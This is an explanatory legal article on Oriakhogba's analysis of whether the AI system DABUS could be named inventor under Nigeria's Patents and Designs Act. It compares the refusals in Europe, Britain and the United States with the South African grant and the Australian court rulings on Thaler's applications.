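# Desmond Oriakhogba on DABUS and AI Inventorship under Nigerian Patent Law

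## The article and the European, British and American refusals it examined

A patent gives its holder a time-limited monopoly over an invention in return for making it public. From 2018 the AI developer Stephen Thaler filed patent applications naming an AI system, DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), as the inventor. The European, British and American patent offices refused the applications. In "What If DABUS Came to Africa?", published in the *Business Law Review* in 2021, the intellectual property scholar Desmond Oriakhogba asked whether the Nigerian patent office would reach a different conclusion.

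Oriakhogba earned his first two law degrees at the University of Benin in Nigeria and his doctorate at the University of Cape Town. His follow-up paper, *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia* (2021), lists him as a senior lecturer at the University of Venda in South Africa. The University of the Western Cape's *Desmond Oriakhogba* staff page now lists him as an associate professor of private law.

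The article is a comparative desk study of statutes, decisions and scholarship. Oriakhogba reviewed the three refusals against the wider debate on AI and patent policy, then placed them in an African context, with Nigeria's patent regime as the main case. No African office had yet ruled on DABUS, and the Nigerian application was hypothetical. South Africa granted Thaler a patent later that year, which prompted the follow-up paper.

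### DABUS and its two inventions

Thaler describes DABUS as a "connectionist" AI, meaning one built from artificial neural networks. According to a client briefing on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, one system of networks generates ideas and another evaluates their consequences.

The applications concerned a food container and an emergency light. According to the law firm note *EPO Says No* (Simmons & Simmons, 2019), the containers interlock and have fractal shapes, which makes them easy for robots to pick up, and the light flickers in a rhythm that is difficult to ignore. Thaler filed for the container on 17 October 2018 and for the light on 7 November 2018, both in Britain and at the European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents under the European Patent Convention. The American filings followed in July 2019.

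Thaler said that he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem, that he had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, and that the machine had then recognised that its output was new. He argued that a person who had received the same training and done the same thing would count as the inventor. The English High Court reproduced this statement in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), together with a remark by the UK Supreme Court that nobody had investigated whether it was true. The British patent office took the statement at face value, and the American office did not challenge it. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, published a note objecting that the patent specifications contain no evidence that AI took part in devising the inventions. The rulings therefore settle the legal consequences if Thaler's account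 is true, but they are not evidence that a machine invented anything.

### Inventing, applying and owning

In patent law, the inventor devises the invention, the applicant files for the patent, and the patentee receives it. One person often fills all three roles, but an engineer may devise a new valve at work while her employer applies for the patent and owns it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin gave the employer as a standard example of an applicant who is properly not the inventor. Anyone may apply under the British statute, but to receive the patent, an applicant who is not the inventor must claim it through the inventor, for instance as successor in title (someone who takes over another person's right).

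Thaler wanted DABUS named as the inventor and the patent rights for himself, so he had to explain how he had acquired those rights. He first claimed them as DABUS's employer, on forms he filed at the EPO in July 2019. Nine days later he corrected this to successor in title, saying that he owned the machine. In Britain he relied on ownership alone. In the United States he filed a document that purported to assign him all of DABUS's rights as an inventor, and he submitted the inventor's sworn statement on the machine's behalf.

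Thaler also conceded, in the papers he filed with the EPO, that machines "do not have legal personality or independent rights and cannot own property". Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, to own and transfer property and to sue; humans and companies have it. He was arguing that the machine's owner should hold the patent by default, as the owner of other property would hold what it produces. But if DABUS could own nothing, it is hard to see what it had to assign. The EPO's President later told the appeal board that the two positions contradicted each other.

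Patent offices check in formal examination that an application's papers are complete and in order, and in substantive examination that the invention is new, inventive and otherwise patentable. All three offices stopped Thaler's applications at the formal stage because of the information he had given about the inventor, and none of the three decisions depended on whether the container or the light deserved a patent. Thaler objected that a rule about filling in forms was illegitimately shutting a whole class of inventions out of the patent system. The EPO answered that an application must meet both the formal requirements, which concern the application, and the patentability requirements, which concern the invention.

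### The requirement of a human inventor

The British office was the first to give written reasons, on 4 December 2019. Section 13(2) of the Patents Act 1977 requires an applicant to identify the "person or persons" he believes to be the inventor, and section 7(3) defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. Thaler's patent attorney, Robert Jehan, argued that the definition in section 7(3) should prevail. He said that DABUS was the actual deviser, that "person" already covers companies elsewhere in section 7, and that naming an arbitrary human would mislead the public. He also argued that by naming a machine, Thaler had truthfully identified "no person" as the deviser.

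Huw Jones, the hearing officer who decided the case for the UK Intellectual Property Office (2019), rejected Jehan's argument. He agreed that nobody drafting the Act had contemplated a non-human inventor, but took this to mean that the drafters expected the inventor in section 7 and the person in section 13 to be the same human being. It was already settled law that a company cannot be an inventor. Jehan argued that the meaning of "inventor" might change as technology advanced, as the meaning of the exclusion of computer programs from patentability had. Jones replied that the drafters had meant that exclusion to evolve, and that he could find no sign of a similar intention for "inventor".

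The EPO decided to refuse the applications at a hearing on 25 November 2019 and published its reasons on 28 January 2020. It said in its statement (2020) that the designated inventor has to be a human being. It relied on Article 81 of the European Patent Convention, which requires every application to designate the inventor, and Rule 19(1), which requires the designation to give the inventor's family name, given names and full address. Thaler objected that a strict reading would disqualify people who have only one name. The Receiving Section, the department that handles formal examination, answered that a name not only identifies a person but also allows them to exercise rights, and that things have no rights to exercise. The Section also relied on the drafting history, which refers throughout to natural persons, and on the rights that the Convention gives inventors, such as the right to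 be mentioned in the published patent.

In the United States, the wording of the statute answered the question more directly. Under 35 USC 100(f), the inventor is "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, and section 115 requires that individual to swear an oath or make a declaration. The US Patent and Trademark Office asked Thaler to supply a valid inventor, then denied his petitions against the request. Its *Petition decision* (2020), announced on 27 April 2020, held that under current law applicants may name only natural persons as inventors.

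The three offices agreed, but their statutes were not equally clear. The American Act's definition nearly settles the matter by itself. A machine might arguably meet the British Act's definition ("actual deviser"), and the British and European offices had to rely on surrounding provisions and on what the drafters must have assumed. The American refusal is therefore the hardest to apply to another country's statute, which is what Oriakhogba set out to do with the refusals.

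### The missing chain of title

Even if a machine could be an inventor, Thaler would have needed to show how the right to the patent passed from DABUS to him. He also failed on this ground in Europe and Britain.

Article 60(1) of the Convention gives the right to a European patent to the inventor or the inventor's successor in title. The Receiving Section held that a machine cannot be an employee, because it cannot be a party to an employment contract, and cannot have a successor, because it never held anything that could pass to one. Thaler had compared machines to children, some of whom also cannot give legally effective consent. The Section rejected the comparison because children have rights and the law provides for others to exercise them. It accepted that a machine's owner may own its output under national law, but this is different from holding an inventor's right to a patent.

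Under section 7(2) of the British statute, a patent may go to the inventor; to someone who was already entitled to the invention when it was made, by a rule of law or an agreement with the inventor; or to a successor in title of either. Jones could not fit "owner of the inventor" into any of these categories. He said explicitly that Thaler would not be entitled to apply even if DABUS could be an inventor. He held that the office would treat the applications as withdrawn once the sixteen-month period for naming an inventor ran out, so he did not formally refuse them.

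Jones also considered the policy argument that owners would keep machine-made inventions secret if they could not have the patent. He doubted this, because patents do not motivate an AI system and its owner could publish the results on the internet. But he accepted that the existing system did not cater for such inventions, and thought any change should follow a wider debate instead of being "shoehorned arbitrarily into existing legislation".

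The American applications were incomplete because they lacked a valid inventor, so the case did not require a ruling on title, including Thaler's assignment to himself.

The two grounds call for different remedies. A legislature could allow applicants to name a machine as inventor, and Thaler would still have nobody from whom to acquire the right to a patent. The title objection also depends on a rule that the right belongs first to the inventor, whereas Nigerian law gives it to whoever files first.

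### What the appeals changed

Oriakhogba worked from the first-level decisions. Thaler appealed all three and lost all three appeals, though the reasoning shifted, most of all in Europe.

In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal considered two versions of the container application. It rejected the main version, which still named DABUS as the inventor, because it held that the ordinary meaning of "inventor" is a person with legal capacity. The Board took this meaning from dictionaries and from the Convention's use of the word, and saw no need to consult the drafting history.

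Thaler's fallback version named no inventor and stated that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. The Board partly agreed with him, since the duty to designate an inventor exists to protect inventors and so arguably does not apply where no human inventor can be found. But the second sentence of Article 81 also requires an applicant who is not the inventor to state where his right comes from. The Board read this together with Article 60(1) and concluded that only an inventor's employer or successor in title could meet this requirement. Thaler had written that he was DABUS's owner and creator, so the fallback version failed solely on the question of title.

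The Board also agreed with Thaler that the Convention does not limit patentable inventions to those made by humans. AI-generated inventions said to have no human inventor could therefore be patentable in principle, even though nobody would have the right to patent them. The Board acknowledged this gap and left it to lawmakers, but was not convinced that it did much harm, since it knew of no case law that would stop a machine's owner or user from designating himself as the inventor. The companion decision on the emergency light, *J 0009/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS II)* (2021), was issued the same day with the same outcome.

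In Britain the High Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in September 2020, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his further appeal a year later by two judges to one. All three appeal judges agreed that DABUS was not an inventor, but Lord Justice Birss dissented on what the patent office could do about it. In his view, section 13(2) required Thaler only to state honestly at that stage who he believed had devised the inventions and why he thought the right was his, and Thaler had done so. This view has some merit, because the section concerns the applicant's belief and the office does not normally check whether that belief is correct.

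The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with Birss in December 2023. Lord Kitchin accepted that the bar is deliberately low because the office lacks the resources to investigate every claim. Thaler had still failed to clear it, since he had identified no person as inventor and his ownership of DABUS was no proper basis for claiming the patents. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary (2023), his last argument on title relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer owns the calf born to his cow. The court held that the doctrine did not apply because an invention is not tangible property whose title can pass in that way. It also stressed that it was interpreting the 1977 Act, not deciding whether advances generated by autonomous machines *should* be patentable.

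The American appeal, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), was the simplest. Judge Stark, writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, relied mainly on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to the inventor's belief about "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler relied on section 101, under which "whoever invents" something may obtain a patent. The court replied that "whoever" is a broader term, which covers companies in the infringement provisions, and that the definition of an inventor does not use it. Thaler also argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation, but the court found this speculative and without basis in the statute.

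Most decisions elsewhere have also gone against Thaler. In Japan, the Tokyo District Court in 2024 and the Intellectual Property High Court in 2025 both ruled against him, holding that an inventor must be a natural person. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, lists India among the countries that have rejected his applications.

### Naming a person instead

Lord Kitchin observed that Thaler had never argued that he was himself the inventor, with DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. If he had, the outcome "might well have been different". Two days after the judgment, Thaler filed a new form in a related British application, naming himself as the inventor. The application failed because he kept the accompanying statement that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. In September 2025 the High Court held that his claim to believe himself the inventor was "obviously defective"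 on his own papers.

The judge conceded that the office would not have objected to an applicant who named himself as inventor and did not mention the AI. This is awkward because the rule penalises applicants who are candid. He suggested that a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering.

Courts in two neighbouring countries have been more accommodating, as the same judgment records. In June 2024 the German Federal Supreme Court accepted a designation of Thaler as the inventor who had caused DABUS to generate the invention. A year later the Swiss Federal Administrative Court held that he was an inventor because he had supplied the data and training and had recognised the output as an invention. The finding that he recognised the invention is hard to reconcile with his account in Britain that DABUS did so.

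In the United States, the USPTO's February 2024 guidance applied the criteria for joint inventors to AI-assisted inventions, in which a person invents with AI as a tool, and asked whether the person had contributed significantly. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and replaced it with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which treats an AI system like laboratory equipment or a research database. The system cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. Where one human worked with it, the only test is whether that human conceived the invention, which means having a definite and settled idea of the complete solution. A general goal or research plan is not enough. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, called the change a significant policy shift.

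Applicants commonly claim "priority" from an earlier foreign application so that the office judges the invention as of the earlier date. Under the guidance, the USPTO will also not accept such a claim if the foreign application names an AI tool as the sole inventor.

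## A DABUS application under Nigerian law

Nigerian law gives the right to a patent to whoever files first, so an applicant there, unlike Thaler in Europe and Britain, does not need to show that the right came from the inventor. Who or what invented something therefore matters much less.

The governing statute is the Patents and Designs Act, in force since 1 December 1971. The record for the *Patents and Designs Act (Chapter 344), Nigeria* (1990) at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists one amending statute, the Business Facilitation (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 2022. According to the law firm Adams & Adams's note *The effect of the Business Facilitation Act 2023*, the amendment concerned compulsory licences, which allow others to use a patent without its holder's agreement. It did not change the rules on inventors. The National Assembly's *Industrial Property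 Commission of Nigeria (Est.) Bill* (2025) would repeal the Act, but Mondaq's *A Review of the National Intellectual Property Policy and Strategy (NIPPS)*, which discusses a policy the government launched in December 2025, still treats the Act as current law.

### Who has the right to the patent

The Act distinguishes two kinds of inventor. The *statutory inventor* is the person who first files for the invention, or who validly claims the earliest foreign priority. Section 2(1) gives this person the right to the patent "whether or not he is the true inventor". The *true inventor* is the one who made the invention, and the Act does not define the term further. Section 2(2) gives the true inventor a right to be named in the patent. No contract can modify this right, but it carries no share in the patent itself. If an engineer devises a valve and agrees that a manufacturer may file for it, the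 manufacturer owns the patent and the engineer's name appears on the certificate.

The engineer's agreement matters because of section 2(3). An applicant who takes the essential elements of an application from another person's invention needs that person's consent, both to take them and to file. Without it, all rights in the application and any resulting patent pass to the other person. The rule protects inventors against theft, but it covers only a "person", and DABUS is not one. Thaler could therefore file for its output without anyone's consent, unless a human contributor had a claim to the invention.

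Section 2(4) makes another exception to the first-to-file rule. When someone makes an invention in the course of employment, or under a contract for specified work, the right belongs to the employer or to whoever commissioned the work. Okoro's *Qualification And Rights Of An Inventor Under Patent Laws In Nigeria* (2023) summarises *Uwemedimo v Mobil Producing*, in which the Nigerian Court of Appeal considered this exception in a dispute over an anti-corrosive paint. One of the appellants had applied for and obtained the patent. The court held that the right would have belonged to Mobil if a contract had provided for this. The appellants alleged an oral contract, but Mobil denied it, so the right stayed with the appellants as statutory inventor.

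Thaler's three arguments about title do poorly under these provisions:

- **Employer.** He would need section 2(4), which presupposes a contract. It also entitles some employees to fair remuneration that takes their salary into account, and DABUS has no salary.
- **Successor in title.** Section 24 allows a person to assign rights in an application or a patent, in a document that the parties sign. DABUS has no rights to assign and cannot sign.
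- **Owner of the machine.** Section 2 does not give the owner of a tool any right to what the tool invents.

But Thaler would not need any of these arguments, because he could become the statutory inventor by filing first. Igbokwe (2024), in *Human to machine innovation*, saw that the foreign DABUS decisions could leave autonomous inventions with neither a named inventor nor an owner. Section 2(1), read literally, would avoid this result because it can give an invention an owner even where there is no inventor.

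### Whether DABUS could be the true inventor

In *Lessons for Nigeria*, the Nigerian legal scholars Adaka and Olubiyi cite Oriakhogba's article and one other authority for an argument about standing, the capacity to bring a legal claim. If DABUS were a true inventor and someone filed for its invention without consent or left its name off the patent, DABUS would need to object or sue. The courts and the patent registry would have to hold that it could do neither, because an AI system has no legal personality.

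This is a good argument against treating DABUS as a true inventor. Sections 2(2) and 2(3) give rights to true inventors, and it would be odd to give those rights to something that cannot hold them. But Thaler wanted the patent for himself, and the argument does not show that he could not have it. It even helps him, because if DABUS cannot object, section 2(3) does not threaten his application.

Other arguments rely on the wording of the Act. Mondaq's *Patenting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovations in Nigeria* takes "person" and "he" in section 2 as strong signs that the legislature meant a human. But in section 2(1) these words describe the statutory inventor, who can be a company. Nigeria's *Patent Rules* (1971), which set out the filing procedure, specify which company officers may sign documents. Adaka and Olubiyi accept that a statutory inventor can be a company, but think "he" may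 imply a human when it refers to the true inventor. This is weak evidence, since the same pronoun covers companies one subsection earlier, and Okoro thinks a company can be a true inventor too.

DABUS fails on either view, because it is neither a human nor a company. Section 2(5) doesn't change this, because it only narrows the class of persons who count as inventors. Under it, a person who merely assisted with an invention, "without contributing any inventive activity", is not an inventor. Adaka and Olubiyi infer that an inventor is someone who does contribute inventive activity. Even if DABUS did, as one could argue because the test in section 1(2)(b) is only whether the invention obviously follows from what was already known, not how anyone arrived at it, it would still not be a person. Section 2(5) would also be a problem for Thaler if he named himself, because he would have to point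 to an inventive contribution of his own.

The strongest textual evidence is that, under the Act, a true inventor is expected to be able to sign a declaration, ask to be mentioned and give a name and address. Izuchukwu Chinedo, a patent attorney at Inventa, relied partly on this in *AI and IP law* (2025), where he concluded from sections 2 and 5(1)(f), and from the EPO's requirement of a full name and address, that an AI system cannot be named as inventor. His conclusion is reasonable, but the European comparison is loose because the European rule applies to every application, whereas the Nigerian Act requires the inventor's details only "where appropriate".

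### What the registrar checks

Under section 3(1), an application must contain the applicant's full name and address, a description of the invention and at least one claim, which defines the protection sought. The applicant must also pay a fee and, if an agent files the application, supply a signed power of attorney. Section 3(1)(b)(ii) also requires, "where appropriate", a declaration in which the true inventor asks to be mentioned. Under section 5(1)(f), the patent likewise includes the true inventor's name and address "where appropriate".

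The Act does not explain when a declaration is appropriate. Jackson, Etti & Edu's *A Practical Q & A Guide To Patent Prosecution In Nigeria*, a law firm guide, lists it as a requirement if the applicant is not the inventor. The Act could also be read as requiring a declaration only when the true inventor wants to be mentioned, since the declaration is a request and section 2(2) creates a right that the inventor may choose not to use. Rule 11(d) of Nigeria's Patent Rules includes "a declaration as required by section 3 of the Act" among the contents of an application, without repeating "where appropriate". But the rule probably doesn't extend the requirement, because section 3 requires the declaration only where appropriate.

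The registrar examines only whether an application meets the formal requirements. Under section 4(1)(a), he must reject an application that does not comply with section 3(1). If the application meets the formal requirements, section 4(2) requires him to grant the patent "without further examination", including of whether the invention is new. Under section 4(4), the patentee bears the risk that the patent is invalid. The registrar can still investigate to some extent, since Rule 35 lets him demand documents, information or evidence at any stage. Anyone aggrieved by his decision can appeal to the Federal High Court under section 28(5).

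### DABUS as the applicant

An application in DABUS's own name should fail because only a person can be the statutory inventor under section 2(1). Article 58 of the European Patent Convention, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI inventorship on the horizon*, similarly limits applications to natural persons, legal persons and equivalent bodies.

Rule 7 requires the applicant or an agent to sign the application, and Jackson, Etti & Edu note that foreign applicants must use a local agent. DABUS could not sign the power of attorney appointing one, so the registrar would have to reject the application under section 4(1)(a).

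He might conceivably mistake DABUS for a company and grant the patent anyway. The patent would be worthless, because section 32 defines a patentee as a person, and under section 25 only a patentee, or in some cases a licensee, can sue for infringement. A court could dismiss the claim because it had no proper claimant, without needing to annul the patent.

### Thaler as applicant, with DABUS as true inventor

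This is closest to what Thaler filed elsewhere. He is a person and could be the statutory inventor, so the difficulty is the declaration, which DABUS cannot sign. If Thaler signed on its behalf, as he did with the inventor's statement in the United States, the registrar could reject the application for not complying with section 3(1). That would be a natural decision if the registry expects a declaration whenever the applicant is not the inventor.

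The registrar could also decide that no declaration is appropriate, because there is no true inventor who could make one. He might then use his power under Rule 28 to let Thaler amend the application to delete the reference to DABUS, and grant the patent without naming an inventor. Or he might issue a certificate naming DABUS without considering the matter. This is a real possibility in an office that, like South Africa's, checks only formalities.

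If the registrar refused the application and Thaler appealed, the Federal High Court would probably find that a machine cannot be a true inventor. It would also have to decide whether wrongly naming a machine as the inventor defeats an otherwise complete application. The Act does not settle this, but Thaler could reasonably argue that the mistake does not defeat the application, because the right to the patent comes from filing.

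A challenge after grant would be harder. Section 9(1) lists three grounds on which a court must declare a patent null:

- the invention is not patentable under section 1;
- the description or claims do not meet the requirements of section 3(2);
- there is already a Nigerian patent for the same invention, based on an earlier application or priority date.

The list includes neither naming the wrong inventor nor breaching section 2. The Act treats industrial designs differently. Section 14 distinguishes statutory from true creators of designs in much the same way as section 2 does for inventors, and section 22(1)(b) requires a court to annul a design registration that fails to comply with section 14. The drafters evidently knew they could make such a defect a ground for annulment, but they did so only for designs.

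A competitor might instead appeal against the grant under section 28(5), as a person aggrieved by the registrar's decision. But even if the court agreed that DABUS was not an inventor, it might only order the registrar to remove its name.

### Thaler as applicant, without a named inventor

Thaler's best option would be to leave the inventor out of the application. If it were otherwise in order and did not mention DABUS, the registrar would have little reason to suspect that a declaration was missing, and section 4(2) would oblige him to grant the patent.

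Thaler might prefer to state openly that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously, as he did in the fallback version of his European application. The registrar could then ask for a declaration signed by the true inventor. Thaler could answer that there was no true inventor, and that he had the right to the patent as first to file. The Nigerian Act does not require applicants to show the link to the inventor that he lacked in Europe.

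The best reply is that section 2 assumes that every invention has a true inventor, even if someone else files for it. Adaka and Olubiyi argue more broadly that patent law is designed around human inventors and exists to reward their inventive activity. They conclude that existing Nigerian law does not protect AI-created inventions. But that conclusion requires both the premise that an AI system cannot be an inventor and a rule that the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, and Nigeria has no such rule. Section 1 also does not make human origin a condition of patentability, so a court would have to read that condition into the Act before it could annul the patent under section 9(1)(a).

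Thaler would also face a novelty problem if he filed for the container or the light today. Under section 1(3), an invention is not new if it was public anywhere in the world before the filing or priority date, and his specifications have been public for years. The registrar could not refuse the application on this ground, but a court could later annul the patent. The example therefore works better for a new invention, or for a filing made in time to claim priority from Thaler's original applications.

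A challenger would also have to find out about the patent. According to Jackson, Etti & Edu, the registry rarely publishes notices of grant, although the law requires it to. Nigeria has no online patent register, according to WIPO's *NIGERIA* page. Section 9(5)(c) also requires a private challenger to show a material interest in having the patent annulled.

### Filing through the Patent Cooperation Treaty

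Nigeria has belonged to the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) since 8 May 2005. The treaty lets an applicant use one international application to seek patents in many countries. According to the European Commission's *IP Country Fiche NIGERIA* (2022), applicants cannot file the international application in Nigeria, but Nigeria accepts applications filed elsewhere at the national phase, when each country decides whether to grant a patent. Jackson, Etti & Edu give the deadline for entering this phase as 30 months from the earliest priority date. Counting from Thaler's first filing in October 2018, the deadline would have been in April 2021.

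This route could make it harder to leave the inventor out. The firm lists the inventor's name and address among the requirements for entering the national phase, without the qualification "where appropriate". An application naming DABUS would at least supply a name, but the registrar would not have to accept it. TechCentral rejects a similar argument that South Africa's patent office had to accept DABUS because nobody had objected during the international phase.

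The route also carries a legal risk unrelated to AI. The registry grants patents through it, but Jackson, Etti & Edu warn that these patents may be invalid because Nigeria has not amended its laws to implement the treaty. Thaler could have avoided this risk by filing directly in Nigeria within twelve months of his first foreign application and claiming priority under section 27.

### Whether Nigeria would follow the foreign refusals

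The Nigerian Act differs from the other three laws at the points where Thaler's applications failed.

| | Europe | Britain | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant identify an inventor? | Yes (Article 81) | Yes (section 13(2)) | Yes (section 115) | Only "where appropriate" (section 3(1)(b)(ii)) |
| Who can be an inventor? | A person with legal capacity | The "actual deviser", who must be human | An "individual" | No full definition |
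| Where does the applicant's right come from? | The inventor (Article 60(1)) | The inventor, directly or indirectly (section 7(2)) | The DABUS decision did not reach this | Filing first (section 2(1)) |

Nigeria would probably agree with the other offices that DABUS is not an inventor. It is much less certain that Thaler would be refused a patent. If he named DABUS as the inventor, the registrar could justify either refusing the application or granting a patent to Thaler alone. If he named no inventor and filed directly, the registrar seems more likely to grant the patent than to refuse it.

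There appears to be no Nigerian ruling on AI inventorship as of 2026. A Nigerian court might find the UK Supreme Court's decision persuasive on what an inventor is. But a judge who relied on it to deny Thaler the patent altogether would have to explain why the same result follows under the Nigerian Act, which gives the right to a patent to the first person to file.

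## The South African grant and the Australian judgments

In July 2021 South Africa granted Thaler a patent that names DABUS as the inventor, which could conceivably happen in Nigeria too. Two days later an Australian judge held that an AI system can be an inventor. Oriakhogba's follow-up paper is about these two decisions.

### How South Africa granted the patent

Thaler sought the South African patent through a PCT application filed in September 2019, which covered the container and devices for attracting attention. He named DABUS as the inventor and stated that an AI had generated the invention autonomously. According to Dennemeyer's *South Africa and Australia tackle AI inventorship in patents* (2021), the Companies and Intellectual Property Commission (CIPC), which runs South Africa's patent office, issued a notice of acceptance on 24 June 2021. Patent 2021/03242 was granted on 28 July,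 when the CIPC published the acceptance in its Patent Journal. Thaler is the patentee, although some accounts describe the patent as granted to DABUS. His lawyer Ryan Abbott, quoted in Managing IP's *DABUS*, called the grant a key step towards encouraging people to make and use inventive AI.

The outcome in South Africa differed because of what the CIPC checks at the formal stage. The usual explanation, that South Africa has only formal examination, is incomplete because the European, British and American offices stopped Thaler at that same stage. *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law* (Mupangavanhu, 2025) quotes Oriakhogba's explanation that the CIPC usually ignores whether the inventor and the applicant qualify under section 27(1) of the Patents Act 57 of 1978. The Commissioner of Patents can consider those questions later, if someone applies to revoke the patent.

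If the CIPC had checked Thaler's right to apply, it would have found two problems. The Act does not define "inventor", but under section 27(1) an application must come from the inventor, from someone "acquiring from him the right to apply", or from both together. The word "him" does not easily fit DABUS, and DABUS had no right for Thaler to acquire. Section 30(4) also requires an applicant who is not the inventor to prove his title or authority to apply, and regulation 22(1)(d) specifies "an assignment or other proof, to the satisfaction of the registrar".

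There is no sign that Thaler supplied either. The standard form, P3, contains a declaration that the applicant acquired the right to apply from the inventor. According to Spoor & Fisher's *DABUS the rise of the inventive machines*, by the South African attorneys Christopher Mhangwane and David Cochrane, this wording was struck out of the form filed for Thaler. The deletion was candid, but it left the CIPC with no account of his right to apply, whereas in Britain he had at least claimed to own the machine.

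### Whether the treaty obliged the CIPC to accept DABUS

According to Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021), the registrar had almost no room to question either the inventor or Thaler's title. Under section 43F(2) of the Act, the PCT and its regulations prevail where they conflict with the Act. Thaler's international application included a declaration of the inventor's identity, and Rule 51bis.2 of those regulations bars a national office from demanding further evidence of it unless the office reasonably doubts the declaration.

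This does not show that the registrar had to accept DABUS. She needed no evidence of the inventor's identity, because the application stated that the inventor was an AI. The remaining question was whether South African law allows an AI inventor, and the PCT does not settle it. Even the Australian judge who ruled for Thaler found no definition of "inventor" in the PCT. The Australian patent office had received the same international application and still asked Thaler to name a human.

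Adams & Adams have a better argument about title. In April 2009 the registrar issued a practice directive on when PCT applicants must prove that they acquired the invention. It waives this proof if the same applicant filed both the international application and the earlier application from which it claims priority. Thaler had filed both, so on its face the directive covered him.

Mhangwane and Cochrane read the directive more narrowly, as meaning only that an applicant need not file a new assignment if nothing has changed since the priority application. In their view, a directive that removed the need for any proof would contradict section 30(4) and exceed the registrar's powers. They accept that she has discretion over what counts as proof, but say that there must be some. Thaler could have explained his entitlement to apply in a separate PCT declaration under Rule 4.17(ii), but did not.

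The structure of the Act supports them. In *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (The IPKat, August 2021), Chijioke Okorie writes that section 43F disapplies subsections (1), (5) and (6) of section 30 for PCT applications. Her list does not include subsection (4), which covers proof of title. The directive may therefore explain why the office let the application through, but it probably would not cure the missing proof if a court reviewed the grant.

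Adams & Adams themselves thought that the patent was "likely vulnerable to attack" and that the grant had no value as a precedent. But a second note from the firm, *AI as Inventor Article*, suggests that the registrar may have endorsed AI inventorship. The first view is more plausible because there is no evidence that she considered whether an AI can be an inventor.

### Justice Beach's judgment

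The Australian patent office did consider whether DABUS could be an inventor. A regulation requires PCT applicants to name the inventor, and in February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that DABUS did not qualify and that the application had lapsed. Thaler asked the courts to review this decision.

The dispute turned on section 15(1) of Australia's Patents Act 1990, which allows the office to grant a patent only to a person who:

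- is the inventor;
- would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them once granted;
- "derives title to the invention from the inventor", or from someone entitled to an assignment; or
- is the legal representative of a deceased person in one of these classes.

On 30 July 2021, in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI system can be an inventor under the Act. He first noted that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher" or "computer", and that such nouns can describe either a person or a thing. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and it came to cover machines when they could do the same work. He saw no reason why "inventor" should not develop in the same way, especially as courts already let the concept of a patentable invention evolve with technology.

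He also relied on section 2A, which states that the Act's object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the spread of technology. He thought that excluding AI inventors would leave some otherwise patentable inventions without protection and encourage owners to keep them secret. It might also let someone claim to have invented a machine's output because they were the first to notice it.

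The Deputy Commissioner had objected that DABUS could not pass on a title it never had. Beach answered that the patent office was confusing inventorship with ownership. Only a person can own a patent, but that does not mean only a person can invent. He read "derives" broadly, as obtaining something from a source. Thaler owned and controlled DABUS, so he took possession of its output as soon as it appeared, much as the owner of an animal owns its young. On this view, Thaler could derive title from DABUS even though DABUS had never held any.

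Beach sent the application back to the office without granting the patent. He said only that Thaler had a prima facie claim to title, which the office could examine later. He also considered DABUS semi-autonomous, a more modest description than Thaler's.

The argument from agent nouns shows that "inventor" can describe a machine, but not that it has that meaning in the Act. Beach acknowledged that several other sections seem to be written for human inventors, such as one that exempts inventors from a ban on patent office staff acquiring patents. He thought these sections would not apply to a machine. His account of title mattered more to Thaler, who needed a way to acquire title from DABUS, but it depended on applying rules about animals and crops to an intangible invention. The UK Supreme Court later rejected a similar argument.

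### The Full Court's reversal

The Commissioner of Patents appealed, and on 13 April 2022 a five-judge Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed Beach's decision. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), the judges held that the "person" who is the inventor in section 15(1) must be a human being. Everyone else on the list must trace their entitlement to that inventor, directly or through others, so it was irrelevant whether Thaler owned what DABUS produced. The judges said, "Something without a legal identity cannot give effect to an assignment", and doubted that Parliament had meant "inventor" to have one meaning at the top of the list and another further down.

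The judges found support in the legislative history. Australia's patent statutes of 1903 and 1952 allowed applications from the "actual inventor" or from people who claimed through the inventor, and nothing in the preparation of the 1990 Act suggested that Parliament wanted to change this. The judges conceded that references to a "person" in earlier cases did not settle the matter, because none of those cases had considered a machine inventor. But the courts in those cases had assumed that inventions come from human minds and that patents reward human ingenuity.

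They also said that a court should not decide what policy would be desirable, attribute it to the statute and then call it the statute's purpose, as Beach appeared to have done. The criticism is fair. Section 2A also calls for a balance between the interests of producers, owners and users of technology and the public, and it is not obvious whether that balance favours recognising AI inventors.

The historical argument is less conclusive than the argument from section 15. Nobody disputed that earlier legislators had human inventors in mind, but Beach asked whether the meaning of "inventor" had since broadened. Section 15 is harder for Thaler to answer, because a person who is not the inventor needs some legal relationship with the inventor, and nobody can have one with DABUS.

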